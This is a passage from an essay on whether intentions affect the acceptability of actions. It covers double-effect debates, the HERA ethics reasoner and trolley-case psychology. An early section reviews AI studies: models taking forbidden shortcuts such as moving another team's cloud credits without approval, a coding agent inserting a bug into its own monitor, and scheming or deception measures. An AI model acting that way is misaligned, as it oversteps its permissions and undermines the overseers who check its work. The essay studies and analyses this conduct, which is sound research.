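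Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained one agent on that version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, took the nearby coin and no longer went to the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. A full check would have to fix every relevant combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

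Some philosophers of law would require more than a change in behaviour to attribute an intention. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward might stand in for wanting. But many game-playing agents learn which action leads to high reward in each situation without learning any model of what their actions do, and it is a stretch to call what they learn a belief.

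Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding sentences to its instructions or to the user's message. In one test, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

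In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, and stopped if the user mentioned a banana but not if the user mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", getting the user to say "monkey" became an instrumental goal. GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said the word.

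In a third test, GPT-4 agreed to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives, which is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have registered what the text was about until the user named it. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless.

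Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Adding a sentence to a prompt can simultaneously change which details influence the model's response, what it infers the user wants and which of its learned tendencies apply, so it differs from intervening on a single variable. The aspirin test has the same weakness, since a user who has called an ambulance may also seem more sensible.

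*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to an algorithm's design instead of its behaviour. An outcome counts as intended if causing it is the reason the algorithm has the structure it does. This avoids guessing at a model's beliefs, but the intentions it identifies are those of the people who built the system.

### Measuring intentions in recent models

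More recent experiments change a model's working environment as well as its instructions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

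The comparison closest to a test of intention involves two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The shortcut helped to complete the task in one version and was useless in the other. Models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Removing a benefit is not the same as guaranteeing an outcome, but both show whether the behaviour depends on what it achieves, and here it depended on that almost entirely.

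Blocking the official route had the largest effect. When the shortcut was forbidden, models took it in 4 of 210 runs with the official route open and in 37 with that route blocked. Raising the stakes made no difference. These results fit a system that uses the shortcut as a means to finishing the task. So does a review of the records, which confirmed 83 shortcuts, 74 of them after the model had tried the official route.

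Across all eight versions, the models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one version of the credits task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred the missing credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they measured behaviour, not underlying goals, and they found no sign of coherent planning against the users.

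In a simpler experiment, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The large drop suggests that it picked up the key mostly to open the door. The remaining cases are harder to classify, since the model may have had a general tendency to pick up keys or may have made mistakes.

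Some researchers use the word "intention" more loosely. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a "Deceptive Intention Score" that measures how far a model's answers lean towards a hidden objective. For most of the 16 models they tested, the score rose as the questions became harder. A consistent lean is weaker evidence of intention than a counterfactual test would give, because it does not show that the model would have answered differently had the objective already been met. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) more generally criticises studies of AI scheming for describing models as having beliefs and goals when their findings do not support this.

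Even a clear-cut action can have several explanations. One test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study published by the UK AI Security Institute, records whether a model refuses an instruction to send an email opposing a large purchase of computer chips. A refusal might be sabotage, or the model might think the decision is too important to make without checking with a busy user. The study notes that a model might similarly delete important files because its instructions conflict. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the program that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or just confused, and each would need a different remedy.

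Asking a model about its action does not settle what it intended, because its answer can depend on who it thinks acted. In one test, the model Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When researchers continued the session and asked whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80 per cent of the time. When they showed it the same record as somebody else's work, it never said yes.

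*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a way to investigate a single incident without relying on the system's own account. The method scores how far the system's behaviour served a suspected aim and how much influence the system had over the result. If the evidence is unclear, the method generates and scores similar situations until the evidence supports a conclusion or it reaches a user-set limit. The method suits self-driving cars because they have few possible aims.

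Smith, Chughtai and Nanda explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that goals and beliefs are harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. Food, safety and mating explain most of what animals do, so an observer can guess what an animal wants and then work out what it believes. An observer of a language model knows neither its goals nor its beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

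One way to narrow these down is to look for the beliefs inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity while it was in the maze. The programs recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted that map, even in some cases where the map was wrong.

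## Whether intentions should affect acceptability

A list of intended consequences, however accurate, belongs in a test of acceptability only if intentions affect what an agent may do. Many moral philosophers now think they don't. McMahan writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) that most philosophers thought they did until about forty years earlier. While editing the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, McMahan reviewed papers by younger philosophers that dismissed the principle of double effect in a footnote. Joshua Stuchlik, who has since defended the principle in a book, also writes that many philosophers regard it with hostility or suspicion.

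### The pilot who asks for advice

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot with orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks whether he may drop the bombs. An adviser who believed in double effect would have to say that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson finds this absurd. She thinks the pilot should not decide by examining his own intention.

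In the first half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines a commander asking a Prime Minister whether a raid is acceptable. The raid would destroy a plant and kill civilians, probably weakening public support for the war. The Prime Minister would hardly reply that the answer depends on the commander's intentions.

Thomson, Scanlon and James Rachels each contributed to the objection, which runs as follows:

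1. To ask whether an action is acceptable is to ask whether an agent may choose it over the alternatives.
2. Agents can choose what to do, but they cannot choose their intentions in the same way.
3. Something an agent cannot choose cannot make the difference between an acceptable choice and an unacceptable one.
4. So intentions do not affect whether an action is acceptable. They show what the agent is like.

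The pilot's question supports the first premise. The second and third come from Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé 2019) quotes Rachels's version of the conclusion, that "a pure heart cannot make a wrong act right" and an impure one cannot make a right act wrong.

Thomson also supports this conclusion with another example. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he buys what he thinks is poison to give her, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he would be gravely at fault. She infers that fault and acceptability are separate matters. If intentions matter only because they put people at fault, they do not affect acceptability.

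Scanlon argues that double effect seems right because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise for profit. A critic can fairly say that he was wrong to treat profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he should keep the promise, the answer would have been that he had promised, and nobody would have mentioned his motives. Scanlon treats terror bombing the same way. Killing civilians is not a military objective, so the raid lacks the justification that an attack on a factory has, whatever the pilots intend.

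Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. If someone confides their election plans to a friend who secretly intends to run for the same post, it is wrong for the friend to let the conversation continue, because this exploits the false assumption that the friend is not a rival. The intention matters only because it makes that assumption false.

### Which premise the replies reject

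In reply to the pilot case, McMahan rejects the first premise. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has decided whether the raid is acceptable, so he cannot find one by looking inward. A terror bomber who already has his reason can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and the answer is no. Markoč, who agrees with Thomson's conclusion but rejects her arguments for it, points out that an adviser can answer "yes, in order to end the war" and "no, in order to kill the civilians". Such answers are judgements of an action together with its purpose. People already judge lying this way, since a false statement made without any intention to deceive may be fiction or a joke.

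McMahan gives a similar answer about Alfred. Alfred may not give his wife the stuff, which is in fact a cure, in order to kill her. But he may give it to her with an acceptable aim, and if he can do so without much sacrifice, he may even have to. His unwillingness to act on a better aim does not remove that option. But Alfred believes the stuff is poison, so he could not know of any good reason to give it to her. McMahan regards this as a separate problem about false beliefs, because it would also arise for a devoted husband who mistook the cure for poison. This seems right. Anyone who says that Alfred may "surely" go ahead is relying on the fact that the stuff is a cure, which Alfred does not know.

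Markoč also answers the argument about fault. Defenders of double effect can say that Alfred's aim makes his act wrong and also makes him blameworthy. They need not claim that he acts wrongly because he is at fault, so separating fault from acceptability does not refute their view.

Thomson, quoted by Frugé, raises a related worry about a patient in terrible pain whose only available doctor would give a lethal injection in order to kill. If double effect forbids the injection, the patient has to go on suffering. McMahan's answer, developed for a military case, is that other people need not prevent every act that is wrong only because of its aim. A commander has two pilots for a justified raid on a military target beside a hospital. One has the right aim but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled but wants to destroy the hospital to spread terror. McMahan thinks the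 second pilot would act wrongly but that the commander may send him anyway. A program that checks someone else's action is in much the same position as this commander, so an action's failing only the conditions about aims may not be a good enough reason to stop it.

The second premise depends on a comparison with belief. Nobody can decide to believe that the First World War began in 1918, even at gunpoint, and Scanlon thinks that people cannot choose what to see as a reason either. Pruss (2020), in *reasons as construals*, restates the argument in two steps: people do not choose which reasons they take themselves to have, and when they act rationally they act for all of those reasons. Pruss finds something like an equivocation in the phrase "reasons I take myself to have". The tactical bomber, for example, might believe that frightening the enemy would shorten the war and therefore counts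 in favour of the raid, without bombing for that reason.

Markoč accepts that people cannot believe things at will, but argues that they still have enough control to have a duty to act for one reason and not another. They can look for evidence, reconsider it and come to see different considerations as reasons.

McMahan's counterexample is a man who could save a stranger's life by making a trivial sacrifice. He would get no thanks or reward, so the only reason to save her is that she needs help, and he does not see that as a reason. Scanlon holds that every action has some guiding aim. If the man cannot choose to see her need as a reason, he has no aim to act on and so cannot choose to save her. By the third premise, he would then do nothing wrong by letting her die. This reply is strong because it shows that the argument would excuse people for the indifference that makes them neglect others.

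In *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*, Heuer (2015) questions the view that intentions are irrelevant to acceptability. Philosophers hold this view partly because they doubt double effect, but intentions might matter in some other way even if double effect is false. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian test is one example, since whether Bob's gift of flowers passes depends on his goals.

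### A purpose that someone could have

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by rejecting an assumption behind the objection, that double effect concerns the intentions of whoever is acting. He does not reject any of the numbered premises. His reply distinguishes between types and tokens of acts. A type is a kind of act, such as bombing a munitions plant, and a token is a single act, such as one pilot's raid on one night.

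On FitzPatrick's account, an act of a given type is acceptable if it has an adequate justification, meaning that someone could pursue a good enough end by acting in that way without intending anything illicit as a means. If the plant's military importance justifies the raid, even a pilot who hates the civilians may fly it, although he acts badly in doing so.

Frugé argues that this version leads to a contradiction:

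1. A raid is acceptable if someone could fly it with a good intention and conditions such as proportionality hold.
2. By the same reasoning, it is unacceptable if someone could fly it with a bad intention.
3. Someone could fly the same raid with either intention.
4. The raid is therefore both acceptable and unacceptable.

FitzPatrick would have to explain why possible good intentions count and possible bad ones do not. Frugé sees no reason for the difference, since good intentions are no more possible than bad ones, and if the actual pilot is malicious, the bad intention is the one that exists. Frugé also argues that if, as FitzPatrick claims, reasons that a good agent could act on can justify an act, then reasons that a bad agent could act on should be able to "anti-justify" it.

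The second step is the weak one. One sound justification is enough to show that an action is acceptable, just as one sound proof is enough to establish a theorem, even if there are also bad arguments for it. The mirror principle would also forbid almost everything, since almost any action could be done with a bad intention. For example, someone could help a stranger across the road in order to rob him. FitzPatrick therefore has a good reason to reject the principle.

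Markoč's more serious objection is that FitzPatrick has given up the claim that intentions matter. FitzPatrick's principle implies that a good person could perform any acceptable action, but good intentions may not be what makes the action acceptable.

HERA's definitions support Markoč here. Suppose a modeller adopts a possible-intention rule, under which an action is acceptable if it meets the five conditions with at least one list of intentions that the constraints allow. Any action that meets the conditions on the act itself and on net benefit has a total utility above zero, so it either causes something good or is good in itself. The modeller can list the action and that good thing as intentions. This list is consistent, the action influences everything on it, and it contains a good aim and no bad one. The action therefore meets both conditions about aims.

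Under this rule, the conditions about aims can never change a verdict, so the other three conditions decide every case. All four bystanders at the switch may pull the lever, including the murderous one.

The relation would still play some role if the modeller also adopted the suggested repair, under which the condition on means forbids only harms that cause an *intended* benefit. Lowering morale would then fail as a purpose for the raid, but destroying the factory could pass. One passing purpose is enough, so the raid would be acceptable under the rule for either pilot, which is also FitzPatrick's view.

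In some ways, HERA's intention relation already resembles FitzPatrick's justifying purpose more than a state of mind. Someone writes it before anybody acts, and it applies to a kind of action regardless of who performs it. A program can read it without introspection. Scanlon's premise about choice isn't a problem either, because a designer can define "bomb to destroy the factory" and "bomb to spread terror" as separate actions with the same effects, and a program can choose between them.

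HERA tests only the list of intended consequences it has and rejects the action if that list fails, even if a better purpose is available. That makes sense if the list describes what a particular bystander wants, but if it describes a possible justification, the program should search for a list that passes.

If the smart home's program had searched for a good purpose during a fire at noon, it would have found people's safety, which was missing from the list, and accepted the evacuation. At night, searching would not have solved the problem with the lights.

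### Directing one's intention

Elizabeth Anscombe defended double effect but thought that Catholics had been abusing it since the seventeenth century. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) blames this abuse on a theory that an intention is an inner act that people can produce at will. On that theory, people can make any action lawful by "directing" their intention, which in practice means making "a little speech" to themselves about what they mean to be doing. One of her examples is a doctrine, which Church authorities condemned, that a servant may hold the ladder for a criminal master as long as he does it only to avoid losing his job. Another is a devout bomber who obliterates a city and tells himself that the deaths are accidental. Anscombe calls it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your end.

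Anscombe and Scanlon both deny that people can intend things at will. Scanlon infers that intentions cannot affect acceptability. Anscombe, however, thinks they are all-important to whether an action is good or bad, and that people cannot change them by making a speech to themselves. Cavanaugh's *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* describes Anscombe's dispute with Thomson as one about whether the distinction between intended and foreseen results is used to evaluate acts or agents.

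A designer who wants an action approved can use the list of intended consequences in the same way as the little speech, leaving off a bad outcome and entering a respectable aim. The next table applies HERA's conditions to lists edited in this way. The merchant and servant cases are new to HERA, and the entry for the merchants assumes that the deaths outweigh the profit.

| Action | Harm left off | Aim listed | Condition that still fails |
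|---|---|---|---|
| The care robot lies | false belief | Mr Smith's health | no harmful means |
| Merchants sell poisoned oil | customers' deaths | profit | net benefit |
| The servant holds the ladder and keeps his job only if the burglary succeeds | burglary | keeping the job | no harmful means |
| The servant holds the ladder and keeps his job either way | burglary | keeping the job | net benefit, if the burglary is bad enough |
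| The bystander pulls the lever out of malice | workman's death | survival of the five | none |
| The crew throw the biggest man overboard out of spite | his death | survival of the others | none |

For the malicious bystander, the designer has to delete the workman's death from the list and add the survival of the five, because the list must include a good aim. HERA at least requires the action to influence whatever the designer adds, but Dennis and Fisher do not.

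The verdict on the servant depends heavily on the mechanisms. If his master keeps him on only when the burglary succeeds, the burglary is a harmful means, however much the job matters. If he keeps the job merely for helping, the burglary is a side effect. With the burglary at −5 and the job at +3, the total is −2 and the action fails. With the job at +6, the total is 1 and HERA approves the excuse that Anscombe condemned. Giving the act of helping a negative value would prevent this, but it would assume the answer, as it does for the push on the footbridge.

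In every case that goes undetected, the harm is smaller than the benefit and does not bring it about, and someone with better aims could have done the same thing acceptably. Editing the list of intentions cannot make an action acceptable if it fails one of the three conditions that do not use the list. So on Thomson's view these edits do no damage, because the list never mattered. On McMahan's view they hide a real wrong that HERA cannot detect from the rest of the model.

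Making the condition on means depend on the list would give designers a new way to manipulate the verdict. Suppose the care robot's lie also gives Mr Smith some company, worth +0.5, and the designer lists only the company. HERA's original rule still forbids the lie, because his false belief causes the benefit to his health. The repaired rule ignores that benefit because it is not on the list. The false belief does not cause the company, and the total is positive (−1 + 5 + 0.5 = 4.5), so the repaired rule permits the lie.

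Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the intended benefit to be large enough without counting the other good effects. Their requirement would prevent this, because 0.5 − 1 is negative, but it would not stop a designer who could find a listed benefit worth 2.

HERA's original rule is harder to manipulate, but it forbids the tactical bomber's raid if the civilians' deaths also weaken the enemy's resolve. Thomson describes a similar raid on a place with both a factory and a hospital, after which the enemy surrenders because children died. She thinks this could hardly show that dropping the bombs was wrong. In a footnote, she says that a version of double effect based only on the order of causes has "no future at all". A modeller therefore has to choose between a causal rule that forbids too much and one that relies on the list. Deriving the list from utilities or behaviour would make manipulation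 harder, since the designer would have to falsify those as well.

### Consequences and changes of plan

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, have the simpler objection that two raids with the same results are equally acceptable. McMahan quotes Jonathan Bennett's view that what the terror bomber does may be morally all right if he considers the harm to civilians and looks for less lethal alternatives. Bennett applies the same requirements to the tactical bomber. McMahan notes that a consequentialist could still count a bad intention as bad in itself, so intentions might occasionally change whether an action is acceptable.

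Anscombe replies that no prohibition could be absolute without the distinction between intended and foreseen consequences. Suppose an innocent person will die unless someone else does something wicked. If people are as responsible for the consequences they foresee as for what they do, then a person who refuses is a murderer, and the only option left is to weigh one evil against the other. This explains why an ethics with absolute prohibitions needs the distinction, but it will not persuade consequentialists, who think people should weigh the evils anyway.

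McMahan raises a harder problem for critics who are not consequentialists. Most of them believe that a just war can be acceptable even though it kills civilians, but that terrorism is not. Without an appeal to intention, they risk having to accept terrorism whenever it works as well as conventional bombing, or to reject nearly all modern war. Scanlon's explanation of the difference is that only a military advantage can justify the deaths. McMahan objects that a military advantage matters only because it helps a just cause to win, which terror might also do. Scanlon therefore still has to explain why only a military advantage can justify killing civilians.

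The distinction between killing and letting die also focuses on the agent, which is a further problem for critics who reject double effect for that reason. In another of McMahan's cases, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and a bystander could prevent it only by suffering several broken bones. The bystander is permitted to let the man die. If the bystander instead shoots the man first, so that his organs stay undamaged and can save several other people, the man is no worse off, yet most people think the bystander is not permitted to kill him. If a fact about the agent can affect acceptability in this case, critics need a better reason for denying that intentions can.

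Another defence is that intentions guide what people do when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests reading Aquinas as making this point, since people who aim to kill their attacker will use more violence than self-defence requires. In McMahan's trolley example, a bystander turns the trolley and then discovers that she can free the workman before it reaches him. On the ordinary side track, she has to free him and nothing stops her. On Thomson's loop, she needs his body to stop the trolley, so her plan gives her a reason to leave him there. McMahan thinks this is much like pushing someone in front of the trolley.

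Scanlon can accept much of this. According to Markoč, Scanlon agrees that a terror bomber is likely to cause more harm in practice because he wants civilians dead. The intention then matters as evidence of what the bomber will do. To isolate the disagreement, Markoč describes a bomber who secretly wants to kill civilians but flies the same mission as a tactical bomber, with the same results. Anyone who thinks that intentions matter in themselves has to say that this bomber acts wrongly, even though his intention affects neither what he does nor what results.

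This defence gives little support to HERA's use of the intention relation, because the list does not guide later choices. Suppose the malicious bystander at the ordinary switch could free the workman but leaves him on the track. If the list contains only the survival of the five, pulling the lever still passes with a total of 4, because HERA does not check whether a less harmful option was available. A rule requiring agents to take such an option would forbid his action without using the list. On the loop, the five would die if the workman were freed, so that rule would not help, and only the condition on means could forbid turning the trolley.

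## How people judge intended and foreseen harm

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute argue from cases, and often from what most people would say about them. Psychologists have put many of these cases to thousands of people, mostly over the internet. Part of the appeal of double effect is that it seems to explain ordinary judgements, and experiments can test that claim, although popular opinion cannot settle whether intentions ought to affect acceptability.

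### Means and side effects

The switch and footbridge cases are a poor test of whether people judge intended harm differently from foreseen harm, because they differ in other ways too. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports that 89 per cent of people would accept turning a runaway train onto a side track with one person on it, while 11 per cent would accept shoving a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. But shoving the man also involves touching him and creating a new threat, whereas turning the train redirects an existing one.

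Their second pair of cases removes these differences. In both, the agent throws a switch that sends the train onto a loop. The first is Thomson's case, where only the man's body can stop the train. In the second, he is standing in front of a heavy object that would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. The first version was acceptable to 56 per cent of people and the second to 72 per cent. A majority therefore accepted each version, and the gap was 16 percentage points, down from 78 in the first pair. The comparison used only the first case each person judged, so earlier cases could not influence the answers. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, with a strong bias towards English-speaking countries.

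Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested a wider range of cases. Their 332 participants read 32 short stories and rated what the agent did, or failed to do, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Six pairs of stories differed in whether a harm was a means or a side effect. In one pair, pulling a lever drops a man off a footbridge. In the means version, his body slows a boxcar that would otherwise hit five people. In the side-effect version, the lever turns the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop the man in front of it there. People rated the means version as less acceptable in all six pairs, but the gaps were only 0.24 to 1.12 points, with a gap of half a point in the footbridge pair.

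Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They separated the studies in which the agent touches the victim only in the means version, as in the footbridge case, from the rest.

| How people gave their judgements | Gap with contact | Gap without contact |
|---|---|---|
| On a scale, the same people judging both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |
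| On a scale, different people judging each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes or no (odds ratio) | about 7 | 2.2 |

The first two rows are in standard deviations. The third gives odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference, and Hauser and colleagues' pair of loop cases has a ratio of about 2. Feltz and May print 19.48 where the table has "about 7", but their figure seems to be a mistake. They calculate it from a log odds ratio of 2.97, which lies outside its confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. A log odds ratio of 1.97 fits both the interval and their test statistic, and converts to an odds ratio of about 7.

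Two attempts to repeat the loop comparison found no gap. In one, 89 per cent accepted both versions, and in the other 77 per cent did. Feltz and May think that such failures most likely reflect small samples, and that the effect without contact is small but real.

They also discuss why physical contact might affect people's judgements. It may help people notice that the agent is using the victim. Alternatively, people may be reacting to a resemblance to typical violence, in which touching and using go together. Experiments on property are hard to explain this second way. In one case, spilled bleach is about to ruin five rare books. Some people think it worse to use someone else's book to divert the bleach than to divert it some other way and let it ruin that book as a side effect. Too few studies use such cases to settle the matter.

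Personal force, roughly the force of the agent's own muscles, may also affect judgements in more cultures than intention does. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries, varying both the agent's intention and whether the agent used personal force. Personal force affected judgements in every cultural region. In Western countries its effect also depended on intention, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive.

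HERA's condition on means does not depend on physical contact, so it cannot explain most of the difference in how people judge the switch and footbridge cases. Lindner and colleagues' planning model assigns a value of −1 to pushing itself, which fits the evidence better.

### A collision instead of a death

Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) explains trolley judgements by supposing that people unconsciously know two legal rules, double effect and a ban on intentional battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent). On this account, the harm that matters in the footbridge case is the trolley hitting the man, not his death.

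This resembles Pruss's answer to the problem of closeness, and a modeller could build it in a similar way, by giving the collision that the plan needs its own negative utility. The means test would then forbid the push, but it would also forbid turning the trolley onto the loop, which about half the people in these experiments accept (48 per cent in Mikhail's studies, as Feltz and May report them). The rule may describe why people hesitate over the loop better than it describes their verdicts.

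### Rules that people cannot state

After people had rated the stories, Cushman and colleagues showed them pairs they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings.

| What differed between the stories | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Acting or failing to act | 81% |
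| Touching the victim or not | 60% |
| Harm as a means or as a side effect | 32% |

In 22 per cent of the explanations about means and side effects, participants were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17 per cent they denied any moral difference between the two. Others said they must have clicked the wrong button, or they assumed facts that contradicted the story. A quarter of the participants had studied moral philosophy.

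Many people who judge harm more severely when it is used as a means would not mention that distinction if asked for their principles, but showing them pairs of cases would reveal it. This gives designers who ask stakeholders to approve a system's rules another reason to ask about the system's behaviour rather than its formulas.

### Whether people see means as intended

In *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (2014), Simon Fitzpatrick complains that those who think ordinary judgement follows the doctrine of double effect have said surprisingly little about the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. The ratings so far show that people distinguish means from side effects, but they don't show that people do so because they regard means as intended.

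In *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, Cushman and Young (2011) had 20 people read stories about life and death. Another 20 read versions with the same structure but trivial stakes, such as a driver who knocks a rock off a cliff road on the way to the theatre. Both groups rated how far the agent intended the outcome and how far the agent caused it. The scales ran from 1 ("very much") through 4 ("some") to 7 ("not at all"), so lower numbers mean more intention or causation.

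| Question | Stakes | Means | Side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended? | life and death | 3.76 | 4.43 | 0.67 |
| Intended? | trivial | 2.88 | 4.03 | 1.15 |
| Caused? | life and death | 2.67 | 3.23 | 0.56 |
| Caused? | trivial | 2.71 | 2.66 | −0.05 |

People rated means as more intended than side effects even when nothing moral was at stake, and the gap was, if anything, larger in those cases. A modeller who lists means as intended therefore follows ordinary usage as well as Foot's definition. But people also rated side effects about 4, so they regarded them as intended to some extent, and the intention relation doesn't allow for degrees.

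The causation ratings are more worrying. Cushman and Young conclude that moral judgement influenced them in the life-and-death stories, where people thought that agents had caused the means more than the side effects. When the stakes were trivial, people thought that agents had caused both equally.

A second experiment, with 500 participants, separated intention from causation by including failed attempts and accidents. In one story, a burglar fleeing a policeman knocks a barrel towards a bystander. He either needs it to hit her, so that the policeman will stop and help, or only needs the policeman to dive out of the way. Participants rated how wrong his behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The table gives averages across this and three other settings.

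| What happened | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent expected the harm and it occurred | 5.75 | 5.44 |
| The agent expected the harm but it did not occur | 5.34 | 4.67 |
| The agent caused the harm by accident | 2.37 | 2.76 |

People's extra disapproval of harmful means remains when the harm never happens, but disappears when the agent intended no harm. As in the case of the failed terror raid, HERA can reproduce the second row only if the modeller lists the planned harm as intended.

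Cushman (2014) notes that most psychological theories treat the distinction between means and side effects as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may give philosophers a reason to doubt its moral importance. That argument seems weaker if Cushman and Young are right that people disapprove of harmful means because they see them as more intended. Defenders of double effect think people should respond to intention.

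### Predicting judgements from inferred intentions

In most of these experiments, participants learn the agent's plan from the story. Outside experiments, observers usually have to infer people's intentions from their actions. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how observers might do this and how their inferences might affect their verdicts.

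The model represents the agent's choice as an influence diagram, a causal diagram with added nodes for decisions and utilities. It first finds the plan the agent would expect to be best and the best outcome the agent could foresee from it. It then removes parts of the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. The smallest sets of outcomes whose removal would change the plan count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later gave a similar definition that fixes outcomes instead of removing them.

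An observer does not know what the agent wants, so the model starts with probabilities. Most agents value lives, but a few want people dead, and some may value a brother far above strangers. When the agent acts, the model uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. If p is the resulting probability that the agent intended to harm someone, and d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the predicted probability that an observer calls the action acceptable is

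0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3d))

The first term is a score for intention and the second is a score for lives. The following calculation simplifies the published model to show how it works. Suppose one agent in ten wants as many people dead as possible and the rest want to save as many as possible. Because of mistakes and other influences, both kinds of agent pick the option they prefer only five times out of six.

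| | Five saved, one killed | One saved, five killed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent meant to kill | 2% | 36% |
| Score for intention | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Score for lives | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Predicted acceptability | 0.85 | 0.37 |

If only the score for lives had changed, acceptability would have fallen from 0.85 to about 0.75. The rest of the drop occurs because someone who diverts a trolley from one person towards five seems to want to kill. In this model, outcomes affect acceptability mainly as evidence about intentions.

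Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the full model on 100 people recruited online. Each read 11 versions of the ordinary side-track case, in which a man throws a switch and each track holds one, two or five strangers or the man's brother. For each version, they said whether his action was acceptable, whether he threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it to avoid killing those on the main track. They were most likely to say he intended to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97. It was 0.95 for a version of the model with three adjustable parameters instead of five.

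The fit is impressive, but it is not evidence about harmful means, because in all 11 versions the people on the side track are irrelevant to saving those on the main track. Only whether the agent wants them dead is in doubt, so the result supports something like HERA's condition against bad aims. For the loop, the researchers show only that the model agrees with the direction of earlier findings, since it counts hitting the man as intended. The same people judged both intention and acceptability, so the correlation cannot show which judgement influenced the other. The agent was always human, so the experiment does not show whether people would judge a robot the same way.

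The model can also use intentions about later actions. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect observers to accept throwing the first switch, which sends the trolley towards the five, if they think the agent intends to throw the second switch too, although this had not yet been tested. In HERA, a list attached to the first action could name everyone's survival as its aim, but HERA's model would still have to include the second action to show how the first one helps.

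Other parts of a causal agency model also matter to people. Kuhnert and colleagues, whose models leave out intentions, found that how difficult a dilemma seems depends on its causal structure. Because this result concerns difficulty rather than acceptability, it supports the use of mechanisms but not the intention relation. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that moral judgements depend on the victim's mind too, including whether the victim consents. A model meant to predict these judgements would need to include the victim's mental states.

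### The chairman and the environment

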